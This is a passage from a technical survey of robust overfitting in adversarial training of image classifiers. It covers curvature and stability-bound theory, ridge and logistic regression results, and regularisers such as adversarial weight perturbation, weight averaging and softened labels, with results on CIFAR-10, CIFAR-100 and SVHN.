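Another explanation concerns how the loss changes with the weights. In a direction of high curvature, even a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot. Each update uses a random batch of images, so the weights keep moving within a small region.

In a 2026 revision of *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, Yuelin Xu and Xiao Zhang treat this region as a cloud of possible networks and derive an upper limit on the cloud's average adversarial loss on new data. Apart from the training loss and some constants, the limit has three groups of terms:

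- The bias terms depend on the slope and curvature of the training loss and on how far the centre of the cloud lies from a nearby reference point.
- The curvature-weighted variance multiplies the curvature in each direction by the spread of the cloud in that direction, then adds up the results. It is large when the weights vary a lot in directions where the loss is sensitive.
- The KL terms measure how much the cloud differs from a distribution that was fixed before training. They increase if the cloud moves far away or becomes very narrow.

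Xu and Zhang estimated these terms at every epoch for the 20 directions of highest curvature. In their model, training is stable only if the curvature stays below $2(1+\kappa)/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\kappa$ is the momentum, the share of the previous update that carries over to the next. With their momentum of 0.9, the limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 380 at 0.01, so a high learning rate acts as a regulariser by keeping the curvature low.

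When the learning rate drops at epoch 100, the cloud shrinks and the variance term falls at once, which matches the sudden improvement in robust test error. By epoch 150, the highest curvature has risen fourfold and the noise in the gradients has doubled. The variance term and robust test error both rise again. In ordinary training, curvature also rises when the learning rate is 0.01, but it falls almost to zero when the rate is 0.001. Xu and Zhang argue that adversarial training cannot make the loss flat in every direction, because fitting the perturbed images well requires a few directions of high curvature.

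The match in timing is suggestive, but the details fit less well. For a settled cloud, their formula gives the variance term in one direction as half of

$$\frac{\eta}{1-\kappa}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{2-\eta s/(1+\kappa)}$$

where $\gamma$ is the gradient noise and $s$ the curvature in that direction. Higher curvature makes the loss more sensitive but also narrows the cloud, and the two effects nearly cancel unless the curvature is close to its ceiling. Far below the ceiling, the doubling of the noise therefore matters more than the fourfold rise in curvature. At epoch 150, the learning rate drops again and the variance term falls sharply, yet robust test accuracy gets worse.

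Another difficulty is that Xu and Zhang saw robustness fall more late in training with larger batches, even though these reduce gradient noise, which should lower the variance term. They attribute the larger fall to the KL terms, although they consider the variance term dominant in the main experiment. The limit is also only an upper bound, so the true loss need not change with it.

Adversarial weight perturbation can test the role of curvature by reducing it. Before each update, it shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the adversarial loss, which penalises solutions in sharp regions. In Xu and Zhang's experiments, this limited curvature and gradient noise and kept the variance term under better control. But the training loss remained high and the bias terms gradually diverged, which suggests that the method may restrain the network too much. Xu and Zhang propose a more selective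 penalty that allows the high-curvature directions needed for robust features. Adding unlabelled images usually lowered the test loss in their experiments without a comparable reduction in curvature, so reducing curvature is not the only way to improve.

### Where the predictions differ

Much of this could describe one process, in which a low learning rate lets the network move into sharper regions of the loss landscape, where it can fit ambiguous images using details specific to one class. Soft labels and weight averaging can interfere with several of these steps at once, so their success is only weak evidence for one explanation over another.

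If labels become less suitable as perturbations grow, a larger epsilon should make the decline in robustness worse. Higher curvature at larger epsilons should have the same effect. When epsilon stays constant throughout training, the decline does worsen as epsilon increases up to 8/255. But Wang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both reduced the decline by strengthening the attack late in training, as the explanation based on a game between attack and model predicts. Memorisation can explain this only if the stronger attack stops the network from fitting the ambiguous images at all. The constant-epsilon runs by Wang and colleagues are consistent with that, since the decline was worst at about 10/255 and smaller at higher values.

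The experiments on individual images also seem to conflict. Training only on easy images avoids the decline, but so does removing images with a low loss. The way the researchers chose the images may explain this. A ranking by difficulty is fixed, whereas an image's loss changes during training. If the low-loss group is updated as training goes on, a hard image joins it once the network has memorised that image, and removing the image then limits memorisation.

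Confusion matrices could help to distinguish two of the explanations. If the network loses features that cars and trucks share, it should more often confuse cars with classes other than trucks. If it has learned false associations, errors should increase mainly between classes that it already confused in training, but in the opposite direction, so a network that mistook cars for trucks in training should mistake more trucks for cars on new images. The symmetry that Wang and colleagues found favours the second explanation, but a full test would compare both predictions on the same network.

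Intervention experiments give the strongest evidence for the learning rate and attack strength as causes, followed by the choice of training images. Adversarial weight perturbation doesn't isolate the effect of curvature as well, because it also makes the training set harder to fit. The shared-feature account still lacks a direct test, such as a penalty that preserves shared features while the labels stay the same.

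### The role of training time

None of these explanations implies that more epochs are harmful in themselves, but they differ in how much time matters. With memorisation and shared features, the harm depends on how closely the network has fitted its training images, so more epochs do harm only if they allow a closer fit, which a suitable target can prevent. The same applies to non-effective features, although Yu and colleagues describe the gap between training and test performance as widening steadily during training.

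Training for a long time at a high learning rate does not harm robustness on new images, at least over the lengths tested. Wang and colleagues add that lowering the rate more gradually only delays the decline, because the model eventually becomes too strong for the attack it trains against. When they combined their methods with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, robustness was still improving in a 500-epoch run.

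Of the explanations, the curvature account comes closest to making training time a cause of the fall in robustness. At a low learning rate, curvature keeps rising as training continues, so a longer run reaches sharper regions. The stability limit must eventually stop the rise, but at a learning rate of 0.001 that limit is 3,800, a hundred times the limit at the start of training.

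## Under what conditions does theory say that longer adversarial training does no harm?

Theory gives a full guarantee only for simple models. The guarantee requires a loss that curves upwards in every direction. A ridge penalty ensures this in a linear model, but ordinary weight decay does not in a deep network. Some of the results come from exact calculations for linear models, which compare the solution that training converges to with more strongly regularised ones. Others come from stability analyses, which follow a training run step by step to bound how far performance on new data can fall behind performance on the training data.

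### A ridge penalty helps even without noise

In the earlier ridge example, the penalty limited the fitting of noise, so the required strength fell to zero when the targets had none. Donhauser and colleagues prove that this no longer holds when the model has to withstand attacks. In their regression problem, the target is exactly $\theta^\star\cdot x$, where the true weight vector $\theta^\star$ has length 1. The inputs vary equally in every direction. The number of features $d$ and the number of examples $n$ are both very large, and their ratio is fixed. If $d$ is larger than $n$, unpenalised gradient descent from zero converges to the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly.

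Robust risk is the expected squared error on a new input after the worst permitted perturbation. Here, a perturbation is permitted if its L2 length is at most $\epsilon$ and it is at right angles to $\theta^\star$, so that it never changes the correct answer.

The estimated weights have a component of size $a$ along the true direction and a remainder of length $b$ across it. The error along the true direction is $(1-a)^2$ and the error across it is $b^2$. Without an attack, the expected squared error $R$ is simply their sum. An attack cannot use the component along $\theta^\star$, but it can shift the prediction by up to $\epsilon b$ through the remainder. If the error on the clean input is $e$, the worst squared error is therefore $(|e|+\epsilon b)^2$. Since $e$ has a normal distribution with variance $R$, the average of $|e|$ is $\sqrt{2R/\pi}$, and the robust risk is

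$$(1-a)^2+(1+\epsilon^2)\,b^2+\epsilon b\,\sqrt{\frac{8R}{\pi}}$$

The error perpendicular to the true direction, $b$, adds to the ordinary error and also makes the attack more damaging. A ridge penalty shrinks the whole estimate, which reduces $b$ but moves $a$ further below 1. The best penalty is zero when there is no noise and no attack, but a positive penalty helps when $\epsilon$ is large enough.

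The table applies the theorem to twice as many features as examples ($d/n=2$) and $\epsilon=0.4$.

| Penalty | Error along | Error across | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.766 |
| 0.1 | 0.294 | 0.212 | 0.506 | 0.749 |
| 0.25 | 0.345 | 0.178 | 0.523 | 0.747 |
| 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.143 | 0.553 | 0.756 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.104 | 0.604 | 0.780 |

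The interpolating solution in the top row recovers half of the true weight and has an equally large component in other directions. This component arises because the examples cover only half of the directions in the feature space, not because of noise. A penalty of 0.25 lowers the robust risk from 0.766 to 0.747 but raises the standard risk from 0.500 to 0.523. Gradient descent with this penalty converges to the ridge solution, so there is little reason to stop it early.

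The gain is only 2.5%, and a penalty of 1 is worse than none. The best penalty grows with $d/n$, but a strong penalty may shrink the model almost to zero. At $d/n=8$, the formula gives the interpolating solution a robust risk of 1.09, compared with 1 for predicting zero on every input. The best penalty lowers the risk to just below 1.

This regression model is trained on clean inputs, so the theorem does not describe adversarial training directly. Donhauser and colleagues left perturbations out of training because perturbations at right angles to $\theta^\star$ would reveal the true direction, while ordinary L2 perturbations usually prevent an exact fit. But L2 adversarial training also converges to the shortest exact fit when the radius is below the threshold found by Ribeiro and colleagues, so the comparison applies there too.

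If every step uses a fresh example, there is no finite training set to overfit. Sabelli (2026) analyses L2 adversarial training in this setting in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*. For squared loss, training behaves like ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty, where the penalty and the learning rate both vary with the ratio of the weights' size to the typical prediction error. If this ratio settles, the weights converge to the ridge solution for the final penalty. Sabelli also shows that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best solution, even without noise in the targets. More steps can therefore make the model temporarily worse for reasons unrelated to overfitting.

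### Adversarial logistic regression

In classification, Donhauser and colleagues do analyse adversarial training. They minimise the logistic loss on inputs perturbed by an L-infinity attack, plus $\lambda$ times the squared length of the weights. Li and colleagues showed that, without a penalty, a classifier that can separate the perturbed training examples converges in direction to the one with the widest margin on them, called the robust max-margin solution.

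They derive the exact robust error of this solution and of the penalised classifier for very large $d$ and $n$, with $\epsilon$ shrinking in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. Numerical solutions of the formulas show a lower robust error with a penalty, and simulations with 1,000 examples agree. In the earlier experiment with 8,000 features, weakening the penalty kept doing harm well after the classifier had reached 100% robust training accuracy.

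In that experiment, early stopping without a penalty lowered both ordinary and robust error. Donhauser and colleagues showed this only in simulation and left a formal proof to future work.

At $\epsilon=0.1$, ordinary perturbations push about 8% of the training examples across the true boundary, which has the same effect as mislabelling them. To rule out this source of noise, the researchers repeated the experiment with perturbations that never cross the boundary. Robust error was similar, and the penalised classifier still did better than the max-margin one.

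Their explanation starts from the L-infinity attack, which does more damage when the weights are spread over many features. In high dimensions, the training examples are almost at right angles to each other, so moving one away from the boundary does little for the rest. The classifier therefore has to use many features to keep them all away from the boundary. A strong penalty keeps the weights small, which makes the logistic loss almost linear. Training then increases the average margin instead of the smallest one, so the classifier can concentrate on fewer features.

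The true classifier in these experiments uses a single feature. Its average margin is large, but its smallest margin is small because some examples naturally lie close to the boundary. Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that maximising the smallest margin therefore leads away from the true classifier, and the weights in their simulations changed as this predicts. The single true feature also matters because it suits L-infinity training, which favours sparse weights.

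Another experiment supports the idea that the max-margin solution is the problem. Flipping a moderate share of the training labels made the unpenalised classifier more robust, because it could no longer separate the data and so did not reach that solution. A well-chosen ridge penalty still worked better than flipping labels.

### How stability limits the generalisation gap

These calculations describe the end of training, but algorithmic stability can limit the harm done along the way. The argument compares two training runs that start from the same weights and go through their examples in the same order, with training sets that differ in one example. If the final weights are always close together, no single example has much influence, so the model cannot have memorised much. If the loss changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between two sets of weights, the expected generalisation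 gap is at most $L$ times the expected distance between the runs' final weights.

When the loss is smooth and convex, a small gradient step on the same example never moves the two runs further apart. Adversarial training loses this property because the worst perturbation can change abruptly when the weights change slightly. In the earlier one-weight regression problem, the adversarial loss is $(|1-w|+\epsilon|w|)^2$. The attack lowers the prediction when $w$ is just below 1 and raises it when $w$ is just above 1. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the slope of the loss jumps from −0.5 to 1.5 at $w=1$. Two runs on either side of this kink can therefore take quite different steps even if their weights are almost equal.

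Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, limit the size of such jumps. The worst perturbed inputs for two sets of weights both lie within $\epsilon$ of the original image, so they are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. If the gradient changes by at most $L_z$ for each unit of change in the input, the gradients of the adversarial loss $h$ satisfy

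$$\|\nabla h(\theta_1)-\nabla h(\theta_2)\|\le\beta\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+\eta,\qquad \eta=2L_z\epsilon$$

An ordinary smooth loss satisfies this with $\eta=0$. The adversarial loss is only approximately smooth, and $\eta$ measures how far it falls short.

Let $\Delta_t$ be the expected distance between the runs after $t$ steps of size $\alpha$. A step on a shared example can add up to $\alpha\eta$ to this distance. With probability $1/n$, the step instead uses the example that differs, which can add up to $2\alpha L$. For a convex loss and $\alpha\le1/\beta$, the two effects together give

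$$\Delta_{t+1}\le\Delta_t+\alpha\Big(\eta+\frac{2L}{n}\Big)$$

After $T$ steps, the generalisation gap is at most $L(\eta+2L/n)\,\alpha T$. The $2L/n$ term shrinks as the training set grows, but the $\eta$ term, which comes from the attack, stays the same. With $L=1$, $\eta=0.001$, $n=1{,}000$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $T=10{,}000$, the bound is 3, of which the attack contributes 1.

### Early stopping and weight averaging

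More steps also bring the training loss closer to its minimum. Xiao and colleagues add an upper limit on the remaining optimisation error to the limit on the gap. If $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, the expected excess loss is at most

$$L\eta\alpha T+\frac{2L^2\alpha T}{n}+\frac{D^2}{\alpha T}+L^2\alpha$$

This expression is smallest at

$$T^\star=\frac{D}{\alpha\sqrt{L\eta+2L^2/n}}$$

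With the numbers above and $D=1$, that is after 183 steps, where the bound is 0.21, compared with 3.1 at 10,000 steps. Nobody knows $D$ or the other constants for a real network, so Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing the stopping point on a validation set.

Averaging the weights from all steps halves the bound on the gap, because the bound on the distance between the two runs grows linearly from zero, so its average is half its final value. In the example, the bound on the gap falls from 3 to 1.5, while the limit on the optimisation error stays the same. The halved bound still grows with the number of steps. Averaging the weights over 20,000 steps gives the same bound as using the last weights of a 10,000-step run, so this result does not show that unlimited training is safe.

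### Strong convexity removes the dependence on time

The outcome is different if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some amount $\gamma$ in every direction. Such a loss equals a convex function $\phi$ plus $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, so a gradient step takes the form

$$\theta-\alpha\nabla h(\theta)=(1-\alpha\gamma)\,\theta-\alpha\nabla\phi(\theta)$$

The factor $1-\alpha\gamma$ pulls both runs towards zero and so brings them closer together. The step along the gradient of $\phi$ can still add up to $\alpha\eta$, as before. The distance now follows

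$$\Delta_{t+1}\le(1-\alpha\gamma)\,\Delta_t+\alpha\Big(\eta+\frac{2L}{n}\Big)$$

Each step adds as much disagreement as before, but it also removes a fixed share of what has built up. The two balance when the distance is $(\eta+2L/n)/\gamma$. Xiao and colleagues thus obtain a bound on the gap that does not contain $T$:

$$\frac{L\eta}{\gamma}+\frac{2L^2}{\gamma n}$$

With $\gamma=0.05$ and the other numbers unchanged, the bound is 0.06. The table follows both recursions over time.

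| Steps | Convex loss | Strongly convex loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 3.00 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 30.00 | 0.06 |

This limits the generalisation gap to at most 0.06 in either direction, which in turn limits the best-to-last drop. If the robust training loss is no higher at the end than at some earlier step, the expected loss on new data can have risen by at most 0.12 since that step. This limit is the same whether training lasts for 10,000 steps or a million.

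The guarantee needs the weights to stay in a bounded region, because a strongly convex loss becomes arbitrarily steep far from its minimum. It also limits only the gap between the loss on training data and on new data, whereas adequate regularisation must also keep bias low. A penalty has the same value on both kinds of data, so it cancels out of the gap even though the bias it causes remains. For example, raising $\gamma$ to 5 would reduce the bound to 0.0006, but the model might then learn almost nothing.

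The term $L\eta/\gamma$, which is 0.02 here, remains in the bound however much data there is. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, show that this term does not come from the solution itself. They prove that if two training sets differ in one example, the exact minimisers of a strongly convex loss are at most $2L/(\gamma n)$ apart, even if the loss has kinks. The corresponding bound on the gap is 0.04 here and goes to zero as $n$ grows.

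The remaining term therefore arises because gradient descent with a fixed step size keeps moving around near the kinks. If the step size shrinks suitably over time, the weights converge to the exact minimiser. For a convex adversarial loss with a ridge penalty, the end point of training is then stable, and no term in the bound grows with training time.

### Weight decay and negative curvature

Weight decay rarely makes the loss of a deep network strongly convex, because the loss curves downwards in some directions. If the lowest curvature is $-l$, weight decay of strength $\gamma$ raises it to $\gamma-l$, so the contraction argument works if and only if $\gamma > l$.

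The earlier two-weight network, with loss $\frac12(uv-1)^2$ plus weight decay, shows how strong the decay may need to be. When both weights are zero, the unpenalised loss has a curvature of −1 in one direction, so the decay would have to be stronger than 1 to offset it. Decay that strong stops this network from learning anything.

In 2024, Xiao and colleagues proposed a penalty that avoids this conflict by pulling the weights $w$ towards a moving anchor $u$ instead of towards zero. Training alternates between lowering

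$$h(w)+\frac p2\,\|w-u\|^2$$

and moving the anchor part of the way towards the new weights. The penalty vanishes when the weights reach the anchor, so the best solutions are the same as without it. This allows $p$ to be larger than $l$ without forcing the weights to stay small. The anchor is a running average of the weights, and the method turns into ordinary weight averaging as $p$ approaches zero.

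The bound for this method has no term that depends on $\epsilon$ alone. For a convex loss, it is proportional to $\alpha T/n$ if each inner problem is solved accurately enough. For a loss with limited negative curvature, it grows as $T^q/n$ if the step size shrinks, where $q$ is below 1. The bound still increases with training time on a fixed dataset, but more data can offset the increase, which is impossible with the earlier bound for gradient descent.

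The difference appeared in a small experiment that fitted ten parameters using a loss with kinks and between 10 and 100,000 examples. As the data grew, the generalisation gap of ordinary stochastic gradient descent did not shrink to zero, while the new method's gap soon did.

The method stopped robust test accuracy from falling during 200 epochs of training image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 50.8% to 51.7% with the standard adversarial loss, and from 51.9% to 55.2% with TRADES. Xiao and colleagues report that weight averaging gives similar robustness in practice but has no guarantee of stability.

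### What the bounds leave unexplained

A growing upper bound does not prove that performance gets worse. In the example, the convex bound reaches 30 after 100,000 steps, while a ten-class classifier that guesses uniformly has a cross-entropy loss of only 2.3. At that point, the bound gives no useful information about the model.

Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound in their 2022 paper. They construct a convex loss for which the distance between two runs grows at least in proportion to

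$$\eta\alpha\sqrt T+\frac{L\alpha T}{n}$$

In this construction, each step moves one of the runs in a new direction at right angles to the earlier ones, so the distance between the runs' weights grows with the square root of the number of steps. Some instability is therefore real, not an artifact of loose analysis. But the result only concerns the distance between weights in a purpose-built problem, and doesn't show that robust accuracy on new images has to fall.

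To match the theory more closely, Xiao and colleagues trained networks at a fixed learning rate of 0.01 with $\epsilon$ from 2/255 to 10/255. Robust test accuracy fell faster when $\epsilon$ was larger, as expected from the bound. With small perturbations the decline was roughly proportional to $T$, and with large ones it was closer to $\sqrt T$.

The theory is less good at explaining when robust test accuracy starts to fall under the usual 200-epoch schedule, which cuts the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. For a convex loss, the bound grows with the sum of the step sizes. About 95% of that sum comes from the first 100 epochs, when robust test accuracy is still rising. Accuracy starts to fall after the first cut, when the bound has almost stopped growing. A low learning rate evidently lets networks fit their training images in a way that a worst-case distance between runs does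 not capture.

### More detailed stability bounds

*On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (2021) had already linked poor stability to points where the adversarial loss has no well-defined slope, and proposed adding noise during training as a remedy. Its bound did not depend on $\epsilon$, so it could not explain why small perturbations do little harm. Later papers have tried other ways to make the bounds more realistic.

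Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, average over possible training sets instead of assuming the worst one. Their bounds depend on the noise in the gradients and the quality of the starting weights, which suggests starting where the adversarial loss is low and not too sharply curved. For convex losses, the bound still contains the term $L\eta\alpha T$, so it grows with both $\epsilon$ and the number of steps. Most of the analysis also assumes a single pass through the data, whereas robust overfitting develops over many passes.

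Training on several computers does not remove the problem either. In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* by Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), each computer trains on its own examples and exchanges weights with its neighbours. Adding computers increases the total data, which reduces the part of the bound that depends on $n$ but not the part that depends on $\epsilon$. In simulations of logistic regression with ten computers, ten examples on each and no penalty, the gap grew with training time and with $\epsilon$. Hosseini and colleagues recommend early stopping.

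How training computes the perturbations may also matter. *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (2024) compares standard adversarial training with free adversarial training, which uses less compute and updates the perturbations and the weights at the same time. The paper's bounds suggest that free adversarial training may have a smaller generalisation gap.

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, focus on how much the perturbation changes when the weights change. Let $q$ be the largest change in the perturbation per unit of change in the weights, ignoring very small weight changes, and let $\Gamma$ measure how strongly the gradient responds to the input. If the ordinary loss has a curvature of at least $\mu$ and $q\Gamma$ is less than $\mu/2$, the expected distance between two runs is at most

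$$\frac{4L}{n\,(\mu-2q\Gamma)}$$

This limit does not depend on training time, and it shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. With $L=1$, $n=1{,}000$ and $\mu=0.05$, it is 0.08 if the perturbation does not change with the weights, and 0.4 if $q\Gamma=0.02$. The guarantee disappears when $q\Gamma$ reaches 0.025, so it requires strong convexity to outweigh the instability that the attack introduces.

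For non-convex losses, the bound also goes to zero as $n$ grows, but only if the number of steps is fixed. It at least doubles with each additional step, so after a hundred steps it is far too large to be informative for a real network.

PGD fits these conditions badly because it uses only the sign of each gradient value. Even a tiny change in the weights can flip the sign of a value close to zero, which moves the corresponding pixel a full step in the opposite direction. If the test uses such an attack, Tian and Mao can no longer show that the gap vanishes with more data. Their bound approaches a constant proportional to $2\epsilon\sqrt d$, the greatest possible L2 distance between two perturbed copies of an image. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, this distance is about 3.5.

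Tian and Mao tested the role of the sign function by replacing it with a smooth curve of adjustable steepness. With a very steep curve, which nearly matches the sign function, robust test error rose after the first learning-rate cut. With a gentle curve, it did not rise when the test used the same smooth attack. But networks trained this way remained vulnerable to standard PGD, even on their own training images. The gentle curve takes smaller steps where the gradient is small, so part of the improvement may come from training against a weaker attack. Tian and Mao caution that upper bounds such as theirs may not be enough to explain poor generalisation, though they consider their experiments consistent with the theory.

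## Which regularisers prevent the decline on a fixed training set?

Some regularisers nearly remove the decline on CIFAR-10 without extra images, and their final models are more robust than models from plain adversarial training that was stopped early. Most of the evidence comes from 200-epoch runs, and these methods work less well on some other datasets. Ordinary weight decay does not prevent the decline, although a badly chosen value can lower robust accuracy by several points.

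With adequate regularisation, the last checkpoint must compare well with both the method's own best checkpoint and the best checkpoint from plain training. Many papers report only best checkpoints, so the first comparison can't be made from their results.

### Weight decay

Rice and colleagues looked mainly at L2 penalties from the usual 0.0005 upwards. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested weaker penalties, because 13 of the 21 methods they surveyed used 0.0001 or 0.0002. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs, cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105, and kept the checkpoint that did best under ten-step PGD. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

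| Weight decay | Clean | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9 | 49.5 | 46.4 |
| 0.0002 | 86.1 | 52.1 | 48.7 |
| 0.0005 | 86.1 | 56.6 | 52.2 |

Raising weight decay to 0.0005 hardly changes clean accuracy but increases AutoAttack accuracy by almost 6 points, so someone tuning the decay on clean accuracy would have little reason to choose that value. Raising the decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 also made TRADES more robust, by 2 to 4 points. Some older comparisons between training methods therefore partly reflected differences in weight decay.

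With weaker weight decay, the networks learned faster at first and overfitted sooner. Even when Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate before overfitting began, a weight decay of 0.0005 gave the most robust network. The stronger decay thus improves the best checkpoint as well as postponing the decline. It does not prevent the decline, since robustness still fell by 8 points in Rice and colleagues' runs, which used the same value. The 110-epoch runs had only ten epochs after the first learning-rate cut, too few to show the whole decline.

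The right strength of weight decay also depends on the network. With several alternative activation functions (the non-linear functions between a network's layers), a weight decay of 0.0005 made the results much worse, so Pang and colleagues used 0.00005 instead.

### Perturbing the weights as well as the images

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) proposes attacking the network's weights during training as well as its input. The objective has two maximisations, one inside the other:

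$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;L\big(f_{w+v}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Each image has its own perturbation $\delta_i$, but all the images share a single shift $v$ of the weights. The norm of the shift in layer $l$ is at most $\gamma$ times the norm of that layer's weights. If a layer's weights have a norm of 20 and $\gamma$ is 0.005, the shift has a norm of at most 0.1. The limit is relative because the scale of a layer can be arbitrary. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 does not change the output.

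Each training step has four parts:

1. PGD perturbs the images in the batch as usual.
2. One gradient step on the weights raises the average loss on those perturbed images, within the size limit.
3. The optimiser computes the ordinary training gradient at the shifted weights.
4. It then removes the shift and applies this gradient to the original weights.

The extra work lengthens training by about 8%. More gradient steps on the weights brought little further improvement.

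The shift acts as a penalty on curvature. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance $r$ in a direction of curvature $s$ raises the loss by about $sr^2/2$. With $r=0.1$, the loss rises by 0.005 if the curvature is 1 and by 0.5 if it is 100. Two solutions with the same training loss can have very different losses after the shift, so training favours the flatter one.

The researchers trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with $\gamma$ = 0.01 and the same attack limits as Rice and colleagues. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under 20-step PGD.

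| Dataset | Attack | Plain: best | Plain: last | Perturbed weights: best | Perturbed weights: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | L-infinity | 53.4 | 44.5 | 59.1 | 55.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 52.8 | 44.4 | 55.4 | 54.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity | 27.2 | 20.8 | 30.7 | 30.3 |
| SVHN | L2 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 72.6 | 67.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 69.2 | 65.9 | 72.7 | 72.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | L2 | 41.3 | 35.3 | 45.6 | 44.7 |

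In all six cases, the last checkpoint of training with perturbed weights is more robust than the best checkpoint of plain training. Perturbing the weights therefore improves robustness more than early stopping could, even though the best checkpoints were chosen by test accuracy, which inflates their scores.

The best-to-last drop is below 1 point on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but on SVHN it is still 3.3 points with the L-infinity attack and 4.8 with the L2 attack. The L2 drop is larger than the 1.8 points of plain training. This difference between datasets may explain why later papers disagree about the method. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) calls it an effective remedy for robust overfitting, which fits the CIFAR results better. The SVHN results are closer to the view of Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), who write in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization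 to Flat Minima* that the method reduces the problem without avoiding it, so early stopping is still necessary.

### Averaging and reweighting the weights

Chen and colleagues combined weight averaging with self-distillation. They trained one network normally and another adversarially, then trained a third partly on the predictions of those two, which are softer than the original labels. The final model uses a running average of the third network's weights. In experiments on five datasets, this method reduced robust overfitting and gave a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than early stopping.

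*Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) tests averaging without distillation. On CIFAR-10, it reports that averaging from the first learning-rate cut onwards reduced the drop under AutoAttack from 5.5 points to 0.3 for a ResNet-18, and from 5.0 points to 1.1 for a Wide ResNet.

Averaged weights change more slowly than the weights that go into the average. After 200 epochs, the average still includes weights from soon after the first cut, when robustness was near its peak. A small drop at 200 epochs could therefore mean that averaging has delayed part of the decline.

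Averaging is also less reliable on other datasets. On SVHN, its AutoAttack accuracy was 40.2%, compared with 45.7% for early stopping. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, averaging did better, reaching 17.9% compared with 14.4% for early stopping. On CIFAR-10, adding averaging to TRADES made the Wide ResNet slightly less robust.

The 2023 paper's own method chooses how much of each recent change in the weights to keep. It sets aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and starts at epoch 100. The method records the change in the weights over every 400 batches, which is slightly more than an epoch. After four such changes, it returns to the earlier weights $w$ and adds back only part of each change:

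$$\tilde w=w+\alpha_1\Delta_1+\alpha_2\Delta_2+\alpha_3\Delta_3+\alpha_4\Delta_4,\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le1$$

If every $\alpha_i$ is 1, training continues as usual, and if every $\alpha_i$ is 0, the model returns to its earlier weights. The method picks the values that give the lowest adversarial loss on the held-out images. A more flexible version chooses separate values for each block of layers.

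With this version, the last checkpoint was at least as robust as the best one. But the average $\alpha$ became very small after about epoch 150 in the ResNet-18 and about epoch 100 in the Wide ResNet, so the weights nearly stopped changing. The method thus works partly as gradual early stopping, and this result does not show that continued training converges to a good solution by itself.

Another experiment confirms that the method depends heavily on the held-out images. When the researchers chose the values on images that the network also trained on, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 49.0% to 41.0%, slightly below plain training after 200 epochs. But the method does more than choose when to stop training, because its final model was 1.5 points more robust than the early-stopped network.

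### Softer labels

Temporal ensembling, which draws on the network's own past predictions, had already reduced the drop in the experiments of Dong and colleagues. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, use the predictions of a weight-averaged copy of the network instead. No other network has to be trained first. For each image, the new label is a mixture of the average model's prediction $P$ and the original label $y$:

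$$\lambda_i P+(1-\lambda_i)\,y$$

The share $\lambda_i$ grows during training, as the average model becomes more reliable. The method also flattens the predictions towards equal probabilities early on and reduces this flattening over time.

Suppose the average model gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 50% for "cat", 40% for "dog" and 10% for "ship". With a share of 0.8, the label becomes 60% cat, 32% dog and 8% ship. If the average model instead gives 60% to "dog" and 30% to "cat", the method subtracts the difference of 0.3 from the share, which falls to 0.5. The label is then 65% cat, 30% dog and 5% ship. The correct class always keeps the highest probability, but the label still reflects the picture's resemblance to a dog.

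*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* softens the labels of difficult images more than those of easy ones. During the first 90 epochs, the method counts how often the network misclassifies the clean version of each training image. It then rescales these counts to a difficulty $d$ between 0 and 1 and sets the target for the correct class to

$$1-(1-\lambda)\,d$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the easiest image keeps a target probability of 100% for its labelled class, while the hardest gets 50% and the other 50% is divided equally among the nine other classes.

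Hard images are treated differently because the network seems to learn little from them that helps on other images. After adversarial training on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the network could classify up to 100% of the hardest 5,000 correctly under attack. A network trained without these images classified none of them correctly. Giving them random labels lowered the final robust accuracy on test images only from 46.1% to 45.7%, whereas removing them raised it to 48.8%.

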